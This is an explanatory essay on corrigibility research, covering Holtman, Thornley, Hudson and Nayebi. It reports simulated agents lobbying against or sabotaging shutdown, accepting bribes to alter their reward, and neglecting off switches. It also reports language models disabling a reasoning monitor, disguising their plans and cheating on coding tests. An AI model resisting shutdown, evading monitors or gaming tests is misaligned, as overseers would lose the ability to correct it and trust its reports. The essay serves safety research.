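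In the simulations, an agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. It can make ten cars per step, and it earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric one. After six steps, people decide they no longer want petrol cars and press a button, after which the agent loses 2 for each petrol car it makes. It can also divert a tenth of its production into lobbying to change when the button is pressed. When it received no compensation and could gain two steps each time it lobbied, the agent delayed the press beyond the end of the simulation. With Holtman's term, it did not lobby at any of the five levels of influence tested, and it switched to electric cars as soon as people pressed the button.

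Holtman also simulated the mechanical arm. The agent could gamble on getting either double production or none in one step, with an arm that pressed the button if the agent lost. An agent with the 2015 term took the gamble even with a 30 per cent chance of winning. Holtman's agent refused it when the chance was below 50 per cent, the break-even point. At better odds, it took the gamble and included the arm, because building the arm used no resources.

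The construction gives the agent a reason not to tamper with the button only if tampering also uses up something the agent values. When pressing or disabling the button reduced one step's production by 1 per cent, the agent left the button alone. When it made no difference to production, the agent was indifferent, and when it raised production by 1 per cent, the agent pressed or disabled the button. Holtman therefore recommends making interference use up a lot of what the agent values. A remote centre could keep sending signed messages that permit the agent to use its normal reward, and the agent would treat a lack of messages as a button press. The agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre to disable this button.

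The new term alone does not stop the agent from neglecting its shutdown equipment. Holtman's agent would not give up a single car to protect its ability to build electric cars later. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever the value the agent could achieve after a press falls below a set minimum, and the agent gave up cars to protect that ability. A similar penalty would make the warehouse robot repair its relay. But the penalty protects only what the new reward measures. Holtman's new reward counts complete cars, so the agent could still build an unstoppable assembly line for petrol engines.

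Holtman attributes part of the 2015 result to a modelling choice. Soares and colleagues treat the agent's utility function as something outside the world that nothing can alter, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent may lose it or rewrite it. As long as the shutdown button might be pressed, the agent then has a reason to preserve the whole function, including the part that applies after a press.

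A large enough bribe can defeat that protection. In one simulation, a cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its compensation term, and the agent accepts an offer of six. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, the agent accepts only when the offer reaches 5,006 cars. Holtman warns that a very large penalty would make the agent devote a lot of resources to defences against giant meteorites, and would let anyone extort cars from it with a barely credible threat.

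Holtman proves that the agent behaves as intended before and after the button is pressed if, among other conditions, it can always choose an optimal action that leaves its reward function intact. While working on the proof, Holtman found another loophole. The agent could build a device that detects the new reward and sabotages the production of electric cars, which would lower the value that the formula subtracts and so raise the compensation. A revised term closes the loophole by making the agent's stored reward function look the same in both halves of the calculation, so the device has nothing to detect. Holtman relies on good engineering as well as mathematics to meet the requirements about pressing and disabling the button.

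### Switching to a new goal

The formula does not require Uₛ to be about shutdown. Arbital's online encyclopaedia entry *Utility indifference* describes the method as a switch from any utility function to any other. The agent should want to keep the switch working, but should not want to cause or prevent its use.

Suppose staff want the warehouse robot to clear aisles instead of moving boxes. Moving boxes is worth 0.8 by the old goal, and clearing aisles is worth 0.5 by the new one. The compensation is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so accepting the change is worth 0.8 in total. If clearing aisles were worth 0.9, the compensation would be −0.1 and the total would still be 0.8. The robot therefore gains nothing by provoking the change or by hiding behaviour that might prompt it. After the change, the compensation is a constant, so the robot works only on clearing aisles.

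If the robot calculates the term at the moment of the switch, as Holtman proposes, every new goal is also worth 0.8, so the robot gains nothing by steering staff towards one that is easy to satisfy. Holtman thinks this use of the button is more practical than a full shutdown, because designers do not have to define safe shutdown behaviour in advance. They need a second goal that makes the agent quickly accept authorised updates. Hudson's corrigibility transformation has a similar aim.

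Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this a seamless transition, in which the agent acts as if it did not anticipate the change and so makes no preparations. If staff plan to switch the robot at six o'clock, and at five it can move a few more boxes by stacking them in an aisle, it will stack them there and start taking them out again at six. Similarly, in the last step before the press, Holtman's factory agent stops production to install equipment that would double its output of petrol cars, and it never uses the equipment.

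Such waste may be acceptable in a robot that doesn't resist, but the same indifference can leave its goal unprotected. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares agents that take future changes to their reward function into account with agents that ignore them. Under certain assumptions, an agent that ignores them has no reason to influence the reward function, so it neither blocks a change by its user nor guards against an accidental one. Designers therefore have to weigh the user's ability to change the reward function against protection from accidental changes.

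A compensated switch also covers only one change. If the new goal is to clear aisles, with no compensation for a further change, then after six o'clock the robot is an ordinary maximiser with a reason to resist the next one. Each new goal therefore needs its own compensated switch to keep the robot indifferent.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asked what must be true of any agent that neither prevents nor causes a press of the shutdown button. The paper's three theorems cover more kinds of agent than the 2015 results because they do not require the agent to maximise expected utility.

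In the first theorem's setting, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. For the warehouse robot, the chances of a press might be 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent and 50 per cent respectively. Its choice affects nothing else. Thornley proves that if the robot meets six conditions, it will reliably try to prevent a press when it would rather keep working than be off, and reliably try to cause one when it would rather be off. The conditions include having consistent preferences, thinking at least one step ahead and preferring a better chance of the outcome it likes more.

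An agent might avoid this result by having no preference about the button, but the second theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely lack one. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Its life may be short or long, and it may find between zero and five facts in either case. Among lives of the same length, it prefers those in which it finds more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one life to the other, and the button affects which one it gets.

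The remaining theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence the button. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and does not care whether it spends an extra day finding nothing before it shuts down. It will then sacrifice the 50 facts today to avoid being off tomorrow. Thornley accepts that impatience could help keep agents under control, but it would also make them less useful.

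An agent can be trusted to leave the shutdown button alone only if it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. Training it to dislike tampering would make it violate one, but Thornley doubts that anyone could tell whether the dislike was general or strong enough. An agent that had learned not to block people's access to the button might still build a decoy, or hide whatever would make them want to press the real one.

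Compensation violates a different condition, which Thornley calls Option Set Independence. Under this condition, an agent's preference between two outcomes does not depend on what else is available. Suppose the warehouse robot can earn 0.8 by using a conveyor or 0.6 by carrying boxes. Being off counts as 0.8, so the robot prefers it to carrying boxes. If the conveyor breaks down, being off counts as only 0.6, and the robot is indifferent between being off and carrying boxes. Thornley sees some promise in this approach but cites the faults that Soares and colleagues found.

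Thornley was also exploring agents that violate Completeness, the condition that an agent must either prefer one of two outcomes or be exactly indifferent between them. If an agent is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one, adding one more fact to the long life is enough to create a preference. An agent with incomplete preferences could still lack a preference between the two lives after that addition, while preferring more facts to fewer in lives of equal length.

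## Two designs from 2025 that write acceptance into the goal

A compensation term makes up for what an agent loses when somebody shuts it down, but two designs from 2025 reward cooperation before anyone intervenes. In one, the agent gets a small bonus for being willing to accept an update. In the other, waiting for permission counts for more than anything the agent could achieve by acting without permission.

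### Paying the robot as if it had refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation turns almost any goal into one that accepts updates, where an update can mean a new goal or shutdown.

1. Designers give the agent a way to refuse updates at no cost. Whenever it chooses an action, it also chooses whether to accept any update that arrives meanwhile.
2. A predictor estimates how much reward the agent would collect under its original goal if it took the action, refused any update and kept pursuing that goal.
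3. The agent receives the predicted amount straight away, whether it has chosen to refuse or accept. If it has chosen to accept, it also receives a bonus, δ.
4. Designers set the agent's discount factor to 0, so it cares only about this round's payment.

In symbols, with Q for value under the original goal:

reward for refusing = Q(action, refuse)

reward for accepting = Q(action, refuse) + δ

Suppose staff are about to ask the warehouse robot to stop. It can keep working, or it can first disconnect its stop-signal receiver, which loses 0.01 in work. The table uses δ = 0.05.

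| Choice | Value under the original goal | Payment after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Work, refuse the request | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Work, accept the request | 0 | 0.85 |
| Disconnect the receiver, refuse | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Disconnect the receiver, accept | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Under its original goal, the robot does best by refusing. If designers only removed the option to refuse, it would disconnect the receiver and get 0.79 instead of 0. After the transformation, it does best by working and accepting. Disconnecting the receiver now only loses it 0.01, because the prediction is already calculated as if the robot could refuse without any loss.

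A robot that is certain its work is worth 0.8 still gets 0.85 for accepting, so certainty gives it no reason to refuse. It gets the bonus whether or not a request arrives, so it has no motive to provoke one. It still plans ahead, because the prediction covers its whole future, but it gains nothing by surviving to collect later bonuses.

The same rewards apply if staff want the robot to clear aisles, even if doing so counts for little under its old goal. The robot also gains nothing by leaving near misses out of its reports, since its reward is set as if it could refuse any request those near misses prompted. The mechanical arm that pressed the button after a losing coin toss is useless here too, because refusing an update does not change the odds of the toss. But, as with a compensated switch, staff have to modify each new goal in the same way.

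Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same in a world where updates sent through designated channels never took effect. A robot whose designated channel is its manager's console, for example, may still defend itself against a thief who tries to rewire it, but it will obey a thief who gets hold of the console. Hudson warns that people who control the channels could redirect an AI from a broadly beneficial goal to their private ends.

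The main theorem covers any original goal that does not include its own survival as an end in itself. The transformed goal is corrigible, and until the first update request, an agent with that goal earns as much of the original reward as it would have with the original goal. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal does better by that measure. Both results assume that an action has the same effects whatever goal the agent holds. This assumption could fail if staff who know the robot's goal treat the robot differently because of it, though Hudson expects them to cooperate more with a corrigible robot.

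The transformed agent also lets people interrupt it halfway through an action. It has already received its reward by the time it starts to move, so it lacks the reason to avoid interruption that an agent would have if it cared about the results of its action.

### Successors and self-modification

The robot might load its program onto a second machine that has no stop relay. To discourage this, Hudson extends the free refusal to cover updates aimed at any machine the robot creates, so it has less reason to make one that nobody can update. The extended version also subtracts a penalty for creating an agent that isn't corrigible, or that might create others that aren't. The penalty exceeds the largest possible difference in value between two actions, so 1.1 is enough if values range from 0 to 1.

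The proof assumes a given list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson does not offer a general definition, but suggests that for now the list could be the actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That list would not include copying a program onto a machine with a faulty relay.

A robot might also rewrite its own goal to make it easier to satisfy. Suppose training has accidentally taught it to value the reward number itself, and it could change its program to give a reward of 1 per round for standing still. An ordinary agent of this kind would make the change. The transformed robot receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so the rewrite comes too late to increase that reward. This works only if the predictor keeps measuring reward by the original goal. If it counted the rewritten rewards, its predictions would favor the rewrite.

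### Two gridworlds and a coding test

Hudson tested the transformation on small neural networks in two grid worlds. In one, an agent has to cross two tiles to reach a target worth 32 points. Each tile shuts the agent down 90 per cent of the time unless it has pressed a button that disables the tile. Only one tile is a designated channel, so the agent should disable only the other. The agent can also refuse a shutdown from the designated tile.

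All the agents first practised for 512 episodes in which they always refused shutdown, and then trained for another 1,024. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times. The table shows what they did when both tiles were active at the start.

| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 50 | 7 |
| 2 points for accepting shutdown | 4 | 50 | 7 |
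| 128 points for accepting shutdown | 6 | 48 | 7 |
| No option to refuse | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Corrigibility transformation, δ = 8 | 57 | 0 | 2 |

The tile sends a request only 90 per cent of the time, so 57 out of 64 is about the maximum. Most of the agents without the option to refuse disabled the tile, as predicted for the warehouse robot. When both tiles were off from the start, every transformed agent reached the target.

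In the other world, agents collect ripe and unripe fruit for 1 point each. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision triggers an update 90 per cent of the time, after which the agent picks only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, standard agents accepted the update about 5 per cent of the time and transformed agents about 98 per cent. Agents that couldn't refuse the update learned to hide their picking of unripe fruit. They picked an average of 5.15 unripe fruits unsupervised but only 0.33 under supervision, compared with about 8 of each for standard agents.

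A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well as the transformation here, at about 96 per cent. But those agents often walked past ripe fruit to reach supervised fruit and be updated, which is the usual problem with rewarding the update itself.

A revision from August 2026 adds an experiment with three language models. They had to write code for tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating. The prompt warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the prompt told the models to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. When it gave them the transformed version of the same goal, they did so 1 per cent of the time. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

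The models still cheated about 92 per cent of the time. As intended, the transformation made them accept being caught but did not improve the goal. The test shows only that models will follow a description of a corrigible goal in a prompt. Hudson expects training on such a goal to be more robust, but has not yet tried it on language models.

### What the bonus cannot fix

In theory, any bonus above zero is enough, and a large one does no harm because it raises the reward for every action equally. But a very small bonus might be hard to distinguish from noise during training.

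The bonus affects only the choice between accepting and refusing. Only the 0.01 in lost work stops the robot from disconnecting its receiver. If the predictor has learned that refusals fail 2 per cent of the time, it assigns 0.784 to working and 0.79 to disconnecting the receiver, so the robot disconnects it however large the bonus is. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't discourage an action that blocks updates without any loss, so engineers have to make sure that interference causes at least a small loss.

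Like a compensated robot, the robot also neglects its off switch and makes no preparations for shutdown, in this case because the prediction assumes it can refuse every request. Hudson acknowledges that an AI might prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect, and leaves vigilance and caution, in Carey and Everitt's sense, to the original goal.

The predictor can learn what refusing is worth only if the agent sometimes refuses during training. Hudson therefore suggests letting some "accept" actions refuse anyway. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a real warehouse some stop requests would fail while the robot still knew little about the floors. A predictor trained for accuracy might also steer the robot towards actions whose results are easy to predict. To prevent this, Hudson proposes having two predictors compete, so that neither gains from the robot's choice of action.

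The transformation does not protect against traps. If the original goal leads the robot to drive across a floor that might not hold, the transformed goal does too, and the robot may fall through before anyone can ask it to stop. Hudson acknowledges that serious damage may occur before an update arrives, and recommends adding methods that make agents more conservative.

### Five utilities in order of rank

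*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by the computer scientist Aran Nayebi, extends Garber and colleagues' version of the off-switch game by letting the robot send messages. Nayebi replaces the robot's single goal with the sum of five utilities, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The example weights below meet the paper's conditions when the task is worth between −0.8 and 0.8.

| Utility | Score | Weight |
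|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 40 |
| Switch access | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as if the robot had done nothing, otherwise as low as −1 | 30 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 25 |
| Low impact | 0 if a set of side goals is unaffected, otherwise as low as −1 | 20 |
| Task reward | the value of the result | 1 |

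The side goals measure what remains possible after the robot's move, such as whether people can still shut it down within one step. If there are ten side goals and each is either met or not, the smallest possible penalty is 0.1 before weighting.

On deference, waiting scores 80 points more than acting alone. Acting alone could gain at most 50 points for truthfulness, 20 for low impact and 1.6 for the task, a total of 71.6, so waiting wins by at least 8.4 points. The robot's confidence in its plan affects only the task reward, so even complete certainty cannot change the result. In the original off-switch game, a robot that was nearly sure of its plan could gain a little by not waiting for fallible staff, but here it would lose 80 points on deference.

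The other gaps work the same way. The agent loses 50 points for a lie and can gain at most 21.6 from it. It loses 2 points for even the smallest side effect, which is more than it can earn from the whole task.

In Nayebi's theorem for a single round, the best policy is to always wait, leave the switch working, tell the truth and have no measured impact, and to do the task as well as possible within those limits. This holds no matter how error-prone the person is or which side knows more, so the design avoids the cases in which Garber and colleagues' robot did better by not asking.

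The proof assumes that the robot can always find a truthful message that leaves the impact penalty at 0. In a warehouse, moving a box might affect one of the side goals, and then the robot would prefer not to move it. The theorem also doesn't prove that the robot would choose to obey an "off" answer, because the rules of the game switch it off before it could ignore one.

An agent can satisfy these requirements and still be harmful. In Nayebi's example, a plan is worth −2, being off is worth −1, and a careless overseer approves everything. The robot waits, tells the truth and then carries out the plan. Nayebi adds vigilance and caution as assumptions to guarantee that people benefit on average.

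Staff also have to approve every action for as long as the robot runs. Kosoy's robot asks less often as it learns, and Hudson's robot never asks but relies on people to interrupt it.

### More than one round

Over many rounds, the points for deference can become a reason to avoid shutdown. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, applies Nayebi's definitions to the warehouse robot.

Suppose staff are about to switch the robot off. It earns 40 points per round by waiting for permission, but only while it is running. If it disabled the switch without permission, it would lose at most 130 points (80 for deference, 30 for switch access and 20 for impact). It could then go back to asking permission before every action and recover those points within four rounds.

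Nayebi's multi-round theorem rules this out by requiring each safety margin to be larger than anything later rounds could add. In symbols, each margin must exceed

2 × (largest possible score per round) × γ/(1 − γ)

For the example weights and γ = 0.999, this is about 231,000, while the margin for deference is 8.4. A larger weight on deference raises both sides, but it raises the margin faster only if γ is below 1/2, a planning horizon of less than two rounds. For the low-impact margin, the limit on γ is 1/3 or less.

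For more patient agents, Nayebi recommends capping the rewards, which is called reward clipping. Designers would have to cap later rounds much more tightly than the current one, because a uniform cap would shrink the current round's margin too. The agent would then give little weight to later rounds. Hudson's design avoids this conflict by setting the discount factor to 0 and leaving all the planning to the predictor.

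The theorem also covers machines that the robot creates, because every new machine must inherit the same five utilities. If an attacker overwrites these utilities, no general test can determine whether the altered agent will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves this with an agent that misbehaves only if some computer program eventually stops, which no algorithm can predict for every program. Checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is still feasible.

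### Errors in the learned utilities

In practice, designers would have to train a model to estimate the five scores. For a single round, Nayebi proves that the chance of a failure (acting without permission, lying or having a measurable impact) is at most

(planning error + 4 × model error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where the Δs are the margins for deference, truthfulness and impact. In the example, these are 8.4, 28.4 and 0.4, so the second bracket is about 2.65.

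The large weights that protect deference also magnify mistakes in estimating it. If the learned deference score is wrong by 0.01 in some situation, the total is wrong by 0.4, and the bound on the chance of failure is 4.2. That bound is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Multiplying all the weights by ten would not help, because the errors and the margins would both grow tenfold.

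"Model error" here means the largest error in any situation. The paper's abstract describes the utilities as learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average, and a small average error does not ensure a small worst-case error. A model could score deference almost perfectly in ordinary situations and still make a large error in the case of the firefighter waving a torch in the dark.

The bound weakens quickly over several rounds because discounting makes a late round count for so little that an agent can misbehave in it and still be close to optimal overall. At γ = 0.3, a ten-round game multiplies the allowance for error by about 73,000. If the model and the planning are perfect, the chance of failure is zero.

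The 2025 version called the framework "implementable" and suggested ways to estimate each score with existing language models, such as factual-accuracy tests for truthfulness. The version published after a workshop in January 2026, also called *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, describes the framework as a formal solution within the off-switch game. In that version, Nayebi says that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models and that the next step is to find practical ways to learn the utilities.

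### New goals and unknown floors

The 2026 version also adds a side goal that the robot's five utilities and their weights stay the same. Nayebi includes it to discourage the robot from changing its own values or getting people to change them.

The penalty depends on what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. If technicians can install an aisle-clearing goal while the robot stands idle, it loses 2 points for blocking them and none for standing idle, so it lets them install it. But if they can reach its circuits only if it drives to the service bay, doing nothing preserves its values and driving there loses it 2 points, which no task reward could offset. The robot would not propose the trip, even if it knew that staff wanted the new goal.

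The 2025 version made the comparison with a world that stayed exactly as it was. Under that rule, a rewrite by the technicians would have counted against the robot even if the robot had played no part in it, so the robot would have had a reason to prevent one. The newer comparison removes that reason. Neither version includes a theorem about accepting a new goal.

Nayebi's design offers more protection against traps than Hudson's, because the robot asks before every action and avoids side effects it can foresee. An employee who knows that the north bay's floor is weak can tell the robot not to cross. If neither of them knows, the employee may approve the trip, and the low-impact penalty will not prevent it, because the robot calculates that penalty from its own beliefs. Nayebi's theorems describe the best policy for a robot with given beliefs, and do not bound the damage it may do while still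 learning.
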